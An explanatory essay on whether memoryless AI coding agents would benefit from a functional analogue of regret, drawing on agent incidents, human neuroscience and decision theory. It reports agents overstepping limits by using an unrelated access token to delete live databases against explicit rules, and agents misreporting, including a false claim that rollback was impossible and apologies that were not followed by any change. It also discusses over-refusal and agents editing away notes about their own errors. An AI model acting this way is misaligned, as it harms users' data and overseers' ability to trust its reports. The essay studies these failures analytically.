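# Would a memoryless AI agent benefit from a functional analogue of regret?

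## What would regret be in an AI agent that forgets?

Regret is a decision-maker's response to seeing that another choice would have turned out better. In people it is an unpleasant feeling, and its function is to link a bad outcome to something the person did and push them to choose differently later. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with little supervision, for instance by editing files, running commands or calling online services. Many agents start each task with no record of earlier ones, so it is unclear how a state with the same function as regret could help such an agent or the people who rely on it.

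A deletion in April 2026 shows the difficulty. PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, was using the coding agent Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a credential problem and decided on its own to fix it by deleting some stored data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The storage turned out to hold PocketOS's live database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to wipe the backups too, but Railway later restored the data. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours.

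The founder, Jer Crane, then asked the agent to explain itself. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes the answer at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments used the same volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It also wrote that it should have asked Crane first or found a non-destructive solution.

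As an apology, this is hard to fault. But VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Cursor's *Rules* documentation likewise says that language models keep nothing between one output and the next, and that lasting guidance has to come from files that Cursor loads. Unless somebody wrote the incident into such a file, the next session at PocketOS would have started with the same model, the same instructions and no trace of the deletion or the apology.

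### How a language-model agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools by itself in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model text containing instructions, a task and perhaps a file of rules. The model produces more text, which may include a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and returns it all to the model, which produces the next step. An *episode* is one self-contained run, from receiving a task to the end of the session.

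A model's *context* is the text it can read while it produces its next output. The context grows as the episode goes on, and it gives the agent access to its own earlier steps. Cursor could describe the deletion to Crane because the command and its result were still in its context.

The model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed in use. The events at PocketOS did not change them. The weights and the context together determine the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps its observations to its actions.

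Even within an episode, the context is an imperfect record. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall details less accurately as the context gets longer. When a session nears its size limit, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise the history and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. A summary that cuts too much could easily omit an early mistake, since the engineers warn that it can drop details whose importance only shows later.

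Many products add *external memory*, records stored outside the model that the program puts into the context in later episodes. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation describes two kinds: files of instructions that people write, and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. A rule that somebody wrote before anything went wrong is just an instruction, but a file works as memory once it holds something drawn from an earlier episode.

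A *memoryless agent* carries nothing from one episode to the next, though it can read what happened earlier in the current one. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd compares such agents to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. This person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn the job's common errors and unusual cases, and Herd thinks supervising them would be maddening.

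Whether an agent is memoryless depends more on its setup than on the model. Claude Code keeps notes for itself by default when it runs on a user's own machine, but generally not in self-hosted environments. Helper agents don't normally receive the notes of the main agent that started them. So the same model can have access to last week's correction in one session but not in another.

### What would count as regret

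A *functional analogue of regret* is a state that registers that another available choice would have been better and changes later behaviour, whether or not the agent feels anything. It has three parts:

- a comparison with an alternative that the agent could have chosen,
- attribution of the result to the agent's own choice,
- a change in what the agent does afterwards.

Cursor's answer to Crane contains a comparison (ask first, or find a harmless fix) and an attribution ("I guessed instead of verifying"), but no sign of a change. It is also weaker evidence for the first two than it looks. Live Science points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The agent gave its account after an upset customer asked for one. This shows that the model can name a better alternative when prompted, but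 not that anything inside it had made the comparison beforehand, or that the comparison would have influenced its next command.

The confession may also put too much of the blame on the agent. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The token had the widest access Railway offers, and the interface the agent used deleted data immediately, while the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The confession Gizmodo printed mentions neither fact. Crane put much of the blame on an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections. Gizmodo's writer went further and said that a confession this forceful would make him suspect the mistake was his own. Where the blame falls affects what an agent could learn from the same nine-second incident. It could conclude that it should check what a token can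 reach, which would leave it useful, or that it should never delete anything, which would not.

An agent can apologise in the right words without changing its behaviour. In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor ignores project rules*, a user describes asking the agent whether it had followed a project rule. The agent apologised, promised to read the rules before each prompt from then on, and almost immediately broke one. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a more recent case from November 2026, in which Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes and told him that he was right to be angry. The apology did not help Baude recover the files, which he got back through Dropbox.

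A case from July 2026 comes closer to the definition. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal web project. The agent had passed the live database to a tool as its "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool empties before use, so the tool emptied all 22 tables. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It inspected the result and told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame. Its behaviour did change within the episode, but only after the data was lost. Abdelwahab writes that agents which make a mistake tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse, so this response probably can't be relied on.

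Disappointment and guilt resemble regret, but the differences matter in practice. Disappointment comes from comparing what happened with what might have happened if the same choice had been made in better circumstances. If a fire at the data centre had destroyed the PocketOS database, the agent would have had a bad outcome to register but no mistake of its own to correct. Guilt concerns a wrong done or a rule broken, whatever the outcome. If the volume had really held only test data, the agent would still have broken its instruction against destructive commands that nobody had requested, so guilt would fit despite the lack of harm. Much of the PocketOS confession is a list of broken rules. An agent that responds only to bad outcomes will learn nothing from a reckless deletion that happens to do no damage, and it may draw too strong a lesson from a sensible one that goes wrong.

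The comparison is useful because it directs learning to the right place. Dix and Kefalidou (2021) argue in *Regret from cognition to code* that regret, when it works well, focuses attention on moments where behaving slightly differently would have greatly changed the outcome. Their simplified computational model of this cut the number of training samples a simple learning program needed by a factor of three to ten. This gives some support to the idea that regret can function without a human mind. The support is weaker for an agent that forgets, because a learning program benefits by keeping what each sample has taught it.

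The regret discussed so far is *experienced* regret, which follows a choice. *Anticipated regret* is regret that a decision-maker imagines before a choice and uses in making it. In the PocketOS case, the agent could have asked, just before running the delete command, what it would wish it had done if the volume turned out to be the live one. The answer (look up the volume, or ask) requires no memory of an earlier disaster, only general knowledge of how deletions go wrong, which a model can have from training. Memorylessness therefore threatens anticipated regret least. Whether people's regret also works without recollection is a question for psychology. Decision theory has a separate, numerical notion of regret.

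### Where an error can leave a trace

An error can change what happens later only if some record or effect of it lasts until then. That record or effect can persist in four main places.

| Place | How long the trace lasts | Who can change it | Open to a memoryless agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the episode ends, or until a summary drops it | The agent, by acting; the user; the program that runs the agent | Yes, within the episode |
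| External memory | Until someone edits or deletes it | Users and administrators; in some products the agent too | No |
| Weights | Until further training alters them | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | Yes, but only through new training |
| Records and systems of developers | As long as people maintain them | Developers, hosting companies, keepers of incident databases | Yes, since the agent need not carry them |

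A memoryless agent therefore lacks one of the four, and it loses its context at the end of each episode. Training can still build a correction into the weights, although Herd notes that this takes time and computing power and has sometimes damaged a model's other abilities. People can also remember for the agent.

In practice, people have done most of the remembering. After the PocketOS deletion, which is recorded in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* listing, Railway changed its interface so that every deletion can be undone for 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups. After a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, the company's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database,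 Admits to Violating Guardrails* covers another deletion, at DataTalks.Club, after which the owner added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent. Changes like these protect against any agent that makes the same mistake, including one that has never made it before, whether or not the agent has anything like regret.

An agent's account of its error can still help people make such changes if it is accurate. The Replit agent told its user, Lemkin, that rolling back the deletion would not work, but he recovered the data by hand. An agent that will forget everything can still pass on information by reporting a mistake promptly, as Claude Opus 5 did, but its report needs to be checked against the logs.

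External memory also depends on people. Anthropic advises users to add a line to Claude Code's instruction file when the model makes the same mistake a second time, and Cursor advises adding rules only after the agent has made the same mistake repeatedly. Under this advice, the user notices the pattern and writes the *lesson*, a short rule drawn from an earlier episode. Waiting for a repeat is sensible for a formatting error but not for the deletion of a live database. Claude Code can also write notes for itself, but it can edit and delete them, and they stay on one machine. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes instead that users can add or delete an agent's memories and the agent cannot edit them. DeChant lists deception among the risks, and an agent that can rewrite its notes could remove the entry about its own mistake.

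An agent may also fail to act on a trace that is in the right place. PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project configuration. By the agent's own account, its instructions included the rule against destructive commands and another, in capitals and with an expletive, never to guess. The second reads as though a person wrote it after an earlier guess had gone badly. Both rules were in the context, and the agent guessed anyway. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model treats such files as context and nothing enforces them, so to block an action regardless of what the model decides, users have to install a separate check that runs outside it.

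### Two tests

A functional analogue of regret that begins after a mistake and ends with the session can limit the damage in that session, but it cannot lower the error rate across sessions. Suppose an agent's policy leads it to delete the wrong data in one session out of a thousand. Over ten thousand sessions that makes about ten bad deletions, and if no trace carries over, the session after the ninth deletion is as risky as the first session. To lower the rate, either the correction has to reach later sessions through notes, training or the people in charge, or the policy has to include the habit of imagining regret before acting.

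A second test is whether the state makes the agent suitably careful rather than timid. An agent that refused every deletion would never repeat the PocketOS error, but it would be useless for much of the work that staging environments exist for. Declining or blocking actions that were safe and wanted is *over-refusal*, and a count of repeated errors will not reveal it. A suitably careful agent would have looked up the volume before deleting it, asked Crane if it was still unsure, and gone ahead if the data was disposable. Both tests measure behavior, so neither depends on whether the agent feels anything.

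## What does regret do for people, and does it depend on remembering?

Most evidence about regret comes from people, who normally remember their mistakes. This makes it hard to tell how much people correct their behavior because of regret and how much because they know what happened. Two kinds of brain damage help separate these causes. Some patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, can follow the results of their choices but don't seem to feel regret. People with severe amnesia still have emotions but soon forget what caused them.

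### How regret changes later choices

Dix and Kefalidou summarise a theory by the psychologists Epstude and Roese, who distinguish two pathways from regret to behaviour. In the direct pathway, people use the content of the regretful thought to change what they do. A developer who thinks "if I had checked which volume this was, I would still have the data" already has most of a plan to check next time. This helps only if the developer has found the right alternative. The indirect pathway works through mood and motivation, whatever the thought was about, so it can help even if the developer hasn't worked out what went wrong. For the same reason, the developer may be slower and more careful for the rest of the day, even with tasks that need no extra care.

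Simple conditioning, in which an animal learns to avoid whatever it did just before something hurt, works poorly once the delay exceeds a few seconds. In Dix and Kefalidou's model, people get round this by recalling the action when the bad result arrives, so that the action and the bad feeling are present together and become associated. The association can later take effect quickly, without deliberate thought about the past. If this is right, people need recollection mainly while they are learning from delayed results, and much less when they use the lesson. Someone with amnesia should still learn from a result that follows at once, but have trouble with one that comes later.

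### Gambling without regret

*The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (Camille, Coricelli and colleagues, 2004) compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had orbitofrontal damage. On each turn, players chose between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two possible results, both wins or losses of 50 or 200 francs. On some turns players saw only the result of their own wheel, and on others they also saw what the other wheel would have paid. Then they rated how happy or sad they felt.

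Healthy players felt bad about losing 50 if the other wheel had won 200, and roughly neutral if it had lost 200. Even a win of 50 could make them unhappy when the other wheel paid more. The patients preferred winning to losing, and they were slightly disappointed when their own wheel narrowly missed a large prize. But the other wheel's result made no difference to how they felt, even though the experimenter checked on every turn that they had registered the outcomes. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes showed normal regret.

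The researchers also tested whether players anticipated regret when choosing. For each wheel, they calculated the gap between its worst result and the other wheel's best result. Suppose wheel A pays 50 or −50 and wheel B pays 200 or −50. A player who picks A could lose 50 while B wins 200, so A's gap is 250. B's gap is 100, because a player who picks B could lose 50 while A wins 50. In the fitted model, a difference of 150 between the gaps more than tripled a healthy player's odds of picking B, after accounting for the wheels' average payoffs. The researchers detected no such effect among the patients, though with five people they could easily have missed a small one.

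Healthy players gained about 367 francs on average, while the patients lost an average of 110. Much of this difference arose because the experimenters had arranged the results so that the wheel with the higher average payoff on paper won less often. Players therefore made money by avoiding regret and lost money by following the stated odds, as the patients did. In a fair game, the patients' approach would have been better. The experiment is good evidence that regret changes choices, but much weaker evidence that it improves them.

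In *Regret and its avoidance*, Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005) had 15 healthy volunteers play a similar game in a brain scanner. In half of the 192 rounds, the computer chose for them. A reward-related brain area responded differently to wins and losses only when the players had made the choice themselves, which fits the idea that regret requires attributing the result to one's own decision. As players experienced more regret over the session, they increasingly avoided choices that might lead to it. Two of the areas involved in regret, the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, became active again just before later choices.

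The scans also linked regret to activity in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. Coricelli and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they think regret rests on a conscious assessment of what one's actions led to. But scans can't show whether people need the hippocampus to learn from a bad choice. To find that out, researchers have to study people whose hippocampus no longer works.

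### Caution without recollection

The oldest evidence is an anecdote that the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède published in 1911. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, he hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. She was later reluctant to shake his hand again, although she had no specific memory of the incident.

Her behaviour had changed in the right direction, but not necessarily because of regret. The pain came at the moment of the handshake, so simple conditioning could explain the change without any comparison between what she did and what she might have done. The evidence is also limited to one patient and one pin. Her caution was crude, too, because without remembering the pin she couldn't look for it and tell when it was safe to shake hands.

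Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad film clips, and on another day happy ones, to patients with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus. Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event* reports that five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the patients remembered few details or none, but the emotion lasted for 20 to 30 minutes.

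This shows that a feeling can outlast the memory of its cause. It doesn't show that the feeling made the patients more cautious, because they had made no choice that could have gone wrong and the researchers didn't test their later decisions. The patients kept the mood that Epstude and Roese's indirect pathway depends on, but lost the information that the direct pathway requires. A person in that state might be more careful for half an hour without knowing what to be careful about.

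The Iowa gambling task comes closest to testing whether people can learn from bad choices that they don't remember. Players draw cards from four decks. Some give large wins but even larger losses in the long run, and others give small wins and small losses. Healthy players gradually move to the safer decks. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reports that players often like or dislike particular decks well before they can explain how the game works. If these gut feelings are enough, people with amnesia should be able to learn the task.

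Most amnesic patients tested have not learned to prefer the good decks. Gupta and Duff (2009), in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, summarise an earlier experiment that found this in six patients. Its ten-second wait between cards, however, might have been too long for people with such poor memories. Gupta and Duff therefore gave the task to five patients with profound amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, once with a six-second wait and once with none. The patients did not develop the matched healthy players' preference for the good decks either time.

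The exception is a patient known as SL, who was 85 and had had a stroke. Playing without a delay, SL developed a normal preference for the good decks. *Remembering and feeling* (Turnbull, 2018) reports that in the first testing sessions SL was polite but unsure who the visitor was, and kept asking questions. In later sessions SL greeted the visitor warmly and asked far fewer questions, but still did not remember doing the earlier tasks. The warmth is informal evidence, but it suggests SL was learning about people as well as cards.

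Eleven failures against one success make it unwise to count on this kind of learning. Turnbull and colleagues say only that it survives in some patients. The others may have failed for a reason other than memory, such as impulsiveness, since amnesia also impairs people's ability to imagine their own future. Craver, in *No evidence of risk taking or impulsive behaviour*, tested this in one amnesic man, K.C., and found no sign that he was reckless or impulsive. Poor memory is therefore the likelier explanation, at least for him.

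*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with hippocampal damage had marked skin responses, a sign of emotional arousal, both before drawing a card and on seeing the result, but never learned which decks were good. In patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps the region that Camille and colleagues studied, skin responses barely changed. Turnbull and colleagues report that many of these patients worked out which decks were bad and went on choosing them. So in this game, neither an emotional reaction nor correct knowledge was enough by itself for patients to choose well. The patients with prefrontal damage resemble the PocketOS agent, which had the right rules in its context and broke them.

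Amnesic patients learn some other tasks normally. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* gives the example of weather prediction, in which people gradually learn from feedback how cards relate to rain or sunshine. The Iowa task may be harder because every deck mixes wins with losses, so players have to combine many results to tell which decks are better. Many risky shortcuts at work are like the bad decks, in that they save a few minutes nearly every time but occasionally destroy a database.

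In every case where something carried over, the brain had kept a trace of it: an aversion in Claparède's patient, a mood in Feinstein's, a preference in SL. Amnesia removes one kind of memory and spares others. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with amnesic patients, treats learning skills and learning emotional associations as separate systems that can survive amnesia. Herd's comparison between a memoryless agent and a person with amnesia is therefore slightly too favorable to the agent, which keeps nothing from its last episode.

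### When regret makes choices worse

A lasting trace doesn't help if it holds the wrong lesson. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’* (2025), Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg had 176 people pick fruit from three trees over 60 rounds. The trees gave ripe fruit with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and players saw only the fruit from the tree they picked. One group had to rate their regret after each rotten fruit in the first 30 rounds, another did so in the last 30, and a control group played without any questions. They scored each pick by the tree's true probability of giving ripe fruit, so the score didn't depend on whether that particular fruit was ripe.

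Players who rated their regret early scored 1.62 points lower than the control group, roughly what a player would lose by picking the worst tree instead of the best one three times. Those who rated it late did no better than the control group, though the researchers had expected them to. These effects are modest, and the questions may have distracted players as well as making them regretful. But the researchers' model gives a plausible reason why early regret would do harm.

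Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every tree, as though each had already given one ripe fruit and one rotten one. The first pick is rotten. A regretful player thinks another tree would have done better and credits each of the other two with, say, half an imaginary ripe fruit. The estimates for those two trees rise to 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6, although the player hasn't picked from either. In simulations, this habit lowered scores whether it came early or late. A more realistic learner, one that imagines the unseen results based on its current estimates, also did worse early on, when those estimates were mostly guesses. Later it sometimes did slightly better than a learner with no regret. Among the human players, those who gave more weight to imagined results tended to feel more regret and choose worse trees.

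This is a problem for an agent that forgets, because however much it knows in general, it starts each session with little information about the particular system it is working on. Any regret it has therefore tends to come early in the session.

Regret can also depend on where a person's attention is. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had 48 people search for an emerald among 36 blocks. On some turns, the players first had to select a few blocks to consider. This had no effect on where the emerald was, but they felt more regret on those turns, by about seven points on a 100-point scale. Regret like this is weak evidence about whether the original decision was bad.

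Petrova and colleagues note that, in daily life, regret can lead people to avoid feedback, take too few risks or ruminate. Dix and Kefalidou regard rumination as a learning process taken too far. Replaying a rare and serious mistake strengthens the lesson, much as engineers train a program on several copies of a rare example, but it can become crippling. People also tend to go on regretting a decision even when they can explain that they couldn't have known how it would turn out.

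Excessive caution is especially hard to unlearn. Someone who gives up an option after one bad result never finds out that it was usually safe. Over-refusal could persist in the same way, since an agent that blocks every deletion never sees one go well.

### Imagining regret in advance

The two gambling experiments also provide evidence about anticipated regret. In both, healthy players' choices fitted a model in which people try to avoid regret as well as win money. Players in the scanner avoided regret more as the session went on, so experience seems to strengthen the habit. Camille and colleagues' patients neither felt regret nor anticipated it. Perhaps people have to feel regret before they can anticipate it, but the patients' brain damage could also have disrupted each ability separately. Both experiments used games with small stakes, so they can't show how far anticipated regret guides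 more important decisions.

People, too, can anticipate regret without an earlier mistake. Coricelli and colleagues mention the Dutch postcode lottery, where the winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can still find out that theirs has won. One possible reason for the lottery's popularity is that people imagine how bad this would feel, which they can do without ever having missed a prize that way. Coricelli and colleagues also say that playing can be considered irrational, so anticipated regret can lead to poor decisions.

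The measure of regret in both experiments compares the worst result of one option with the best result of the other and ignores how likely either is. A disaster with a probability of 0.2 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.8. People in the experiments also considered average payoffs, which limited the effect of this weakness. An agent that considered only the worst regret each command could cause would refuse a lot of ordinary work.

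Forgetting past sessions doesn't impair the agent's ability to imagine a command going wrong, which gives it an advantage over a person with amnesia. K.C.'s case is also mildly encouraging, since he doesn't seem to have needed memories of past mistakes to avoid being reckless.

### What may carry over to a machine

The human evidence suggests that a correction can last without a memory of the event that prompted it. SL needed only a preference for the good decks. For a language-model agent, the nearest equivalent to that preference would be a change in the weights, although SL's brain made its change during the game, without separate training. A written record is closer to the kind of memory that SL had lost.

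If such a record includes what happened, the agent or the person supervising it can check whether the same danger is present this time, which a bare preference doesn't allow. Claparède's patient had no way to work out that the danger was a pin. An agent with only the note "never delete volumes" would be in much the same position. To make the check, it would also need a record of how a deletion meant for staging reached the live database.

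## How does decision theory measure regret, and how much memory does reducing it take?

Decision theorists measure regret by how much worse a choice turned out than the best available choice would have in the same circumstances. The measure applies to programs as well as people. Some theories use it only once, before a choice, so an agent with no memory of earlier choices can apply them. Others add up regret over many choices, so something has to store the running total.

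A simplified version of the PocketOS problem shows the difference. An agent is about to delete a storage volume. It can first check what the volume holds, which always prevents damage but carries a loss of 1 (a minute of work, say). If it skips the check, the loss is 0 if the volume holds test data and 100 if the data are live. If the chance of live data is p, skipping has an average loss of 100p, so checking is better when p is above 1%.

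### Regret before a choice

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives the definition that later work builds on. Let I(f, i) be the income from an act f when i is the true state of the world. The regret of f in state i is

L(f, i) = max over g of I(g, i) − I(f, i)

where g ranges over all the available acts. For the deletion, the regrets are:

| | Test data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
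| Skip the check | 0 | 99 |
| Check first | 1 | 0 |

Skipping the check on live data has a payoff of −100, and checking would have had a payoff of −1, so the regret is 99. Savage preferred to call this gap "loss" because he thought "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out what they missed. On his definition, the gap exists whether or not anyone learns of it, so the definition suits an agent whose session ends before the damage is discovered.

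The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the act whose greatest regret across all the states is smallest. Here that act is checking, since 1 is less than 99. Savage also allows random choices, which let the agent do slightly better. If it checks with probability 0.99, its expected regret is 0.99 in both states. The agent needs no record of earlier deletions to work this out.

Minimax regret doesn't need any probabilities either, which is its main weakness. Savage imagines being offered an even-money bet, in his own day, that internal combustion engines will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. The rule leads to tossing a coin to choose a side, though almost anyone would have thought it sound to bet against. Similarly, the agent would check 99 deletions in 100 even if it had excellent reason to think that only one in a million involved live data. Savage found the rule acceptable mainly when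 the greatest regret is small, and he thought cheap observations could often make it so. In one of his examples, a person must guess whether the odd coin out of three is a penny or a dime, and a wrong guess costs 8. Without looking at a coin, the person can't guarantee an expected loss below 4. Paying 1 to look at a random coin, and guessing that the odd one is the other kind, lowers this to 3⅔, including the payment.

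Minimax regret is still much better than only avoiding the worst outcome. In Savage's example, a ladder may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it isn't. Someone who only wants to limit the worst outcome will throw the ladder away unless a test makes it certain that the ladder is sound. Minimax regret also takes into account the 2 lost by throwing away a sound ladder, so a good enough test can change the decision even without certainty. It therefore guards against over-refusal better than worst-case caution does, because it includes what is lost when an agent declines work.

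*Regret theory* brings probabilities back in. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed it in 1982 to explain why people's choices about money often break the standard rules of rational choice. Bell's paper, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggests that people will give up some money to avoid finding out that another option would have been better. A simple version subtracts a penalty g, which grows with the regret, from the income in each state:

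V(f) = Σ p(i) × [I(f, i) − g(L(f, i))]

Whether the penalty changes the agent's choice about the deletion depends on the shape of g. If the penalty is proportional to the regret, the choice stays the same, because the penalties only magnify the existing difference in average loss. If the penalty is instead a hundredth of the regret squared, skipping the check on live data adds a penalty of about 98 to the loss of 100, while a needless check adds only 0.01. Checking is then the better choice once the chance of live data exceeds about 0.51%, instead of 1%.

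So an agent without memory can act on something like anticipated regret, but it is less clear whether it should. If the figure of 100 already includes all the harm to the user, the penalty counts some of that harm twice and the extra checks waste time. If the figure leaves something out, such as customers' lost trust, the penalty might happen to correct for it. Bell suggests that including regret may make the theory a better guide to how people should choose, as well as a better description of how they do. That is more convincing for people, who have to live with the regret, than for an agent acting on someone else's behalf.

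The larger limitation is that both theories shift the agent's policy once, by the same amount in every episode. Neither helps the agent learn how often the data are live.

### Regret over many choices

Learning theorists measure regret over a whole sequence of choices. In the standard problem, as Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, set it out, a learner follows the advice of one of n "experts" each day and then sees how every expert's advice would have turned out. An expert can be any fixed rule, such as "always check". *Cumulative regret* is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

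R(T) = Σ ℓₜ(aₜ) − min over a of Σ ℓₜ(a)

Here ℓₜ(a) is the loss from choice a in round t, aₜ is the learner's actual choice, and both sums run over all T rounds. Learning theorists say a learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, approaches zero as T grows.

Cumulative regret differs quite a lot from everyday regret because it compares an agent's total loss with that of the best single choice kept up throughout, not the best choice in each round. Suppose that 3 volumes out of 1,000 hold live data, that each check adds a loss of 1, and that destroying a live database adds a loss of 100. Always skipping the check gives a total loss of 300, and always checking gives 1,000. An agent that always skips therefore has a cumulative regret of zero, even though it destroyed three live databases and could have saved each one with a single check. An agent that always checks has a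 cumulative regret of 700. Because both too much and too little checking can increase cumulative regret, it is a fairly good test of suitable caution, provided that the losses are set correctly.

A memoryless agent can do badly on this test. Suppose it chooses between two actions, A and B. In one world, A always gives a loss of 0 and B always gives a loss of 1. In the other world, the losses are reversed. The agent's policy is fixed, so it plays A with the same probability p in every episode.

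- In the first world it plays B in a share 1 − p of the episodes. The best fixed choice costs nothing, so its expected regret is (1 − p)T.
- In the second world it plays A in a share p of the episodes, so its expected regret is pT.

The two regrets add up to T, so the larger one is at least T/2. Whatever value of p the agent chooses, there is a world where it loses at least half a point per episode for as long as it runs. Savage's even-money bet is the same problem with a single round, and tossing a coin to decide gives a regret of exactly ½.

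An agent that could carry one bit from one episode to the next would do far better. It could play A first and switch permanently to B if A produced any loss. Its regret would never exceed 1, however large T is.

This comparison overstates the benefit of memory, though, because a single observation reveals which world the agent is in. The proof also assumes that the two worlds look identical from inside an episode. If the agent can tell them apart by reading a configuration file, a fixed policy can play A in staging and B otherwise, and the proof no longer applies. Finally, the bound is on regret in the worse of the two worlds. If training has already set p correctly for the actual world, a fixed policy has no regret there.

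### Regret matching

A learner has to turn its past regrets into its next choice somehow. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced a simple method, *regret matching*, in 2000. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a round. After each round, the player works out how much better each move would have done against the opponent's actual move:

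r(a) = u(a, opponent's move) − u(own move, opponent's move)

where u is the player's gain in dollars. The player adds r(a) to a running total R(a) for each move. The probability of each move in the next round is then

R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all the moves. If no total is positive, the player picks among the moves with equal probability.

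If the player opens with rock and loses to paper, playing paper would have been better by 1, for a draw, and scissors better by 2, for a win. The table follows Neller and Lanctot's example for two rounds and then adds a third. Each group of three numbers gives the values for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | Own move | Opponent's move | Regrets this round | Running totals | Next probabilities |
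|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three straight losses, the player is back to equal probabilities. This is reasonable because the opponent has played each move once and shown no preference.

The totals are a memory of earlier rounds. Suppose the player again loses with rock against paper in the fourth round. The totals become 3, 4 and 5, so the next probabilities are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. A player who remembered only the latest round would have totals of 0, 1 and 2, and would rule out rock altogether. The regret from the fourth round is the same in both cases, but the player with the longer record reacts to it much less because earlier regrets also count.

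Neller and Lanctot's program keeps a second set of totals, for the probabilities it has used, so it stores six numbers for three moves. It needs the second set because the latest probabilities keep fluctuating, while their average over all rounds settles down. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, the average approaches always playing paper, which wins ten cents a round. A player without totals would have to know the opponent's habit in advance.

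*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) considers play in which everyone uses Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, which compares a player's current move with each alternative. The overall record of play then converges to the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players receive private signals suggesting what to do, and nobody expects to gain by ignoring theirs. But in a simulation of matching pennies, a two-player guessing game, play over stretches of 200 rounds was often far from equilibrium. An agent with a good long-run record can therefore still make long runs of poor choices, and the record does little to help people who rely on the agent during those runs.

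### Counterfactual regret

Rock-paper-scissors has only one decision per round. In poker, as in most agents' work, a player makes many decisions before finding out the result, and a single regret total per strategy wouldn't show which decision was at fault. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, therefore gave every action at every decision point its own regret. A decision point, which game theorists call an information set, is a group of positions that look the same to the player, such as those after a particular bet that differ only in the opponent's hand.

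Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, give the formulas. The *counterfactual value* of a decision point I under the current strategies σ is

v(σ, I) = Σ u(z) × π₋ᵢ(h) × π(h, z)

The sum runs over every ending z of the game that passes through I, and h is the position in I on the way to z. The player's payoff at the end is u(z). The term π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the other players would bring the game to h if this player were trying to get there, and π(h, z) is the probability of going on from h to z. The *counterfactual regret* for an action a at I is then

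r(I, a) = v(σ with a always played at I, I) − v(σ, I)

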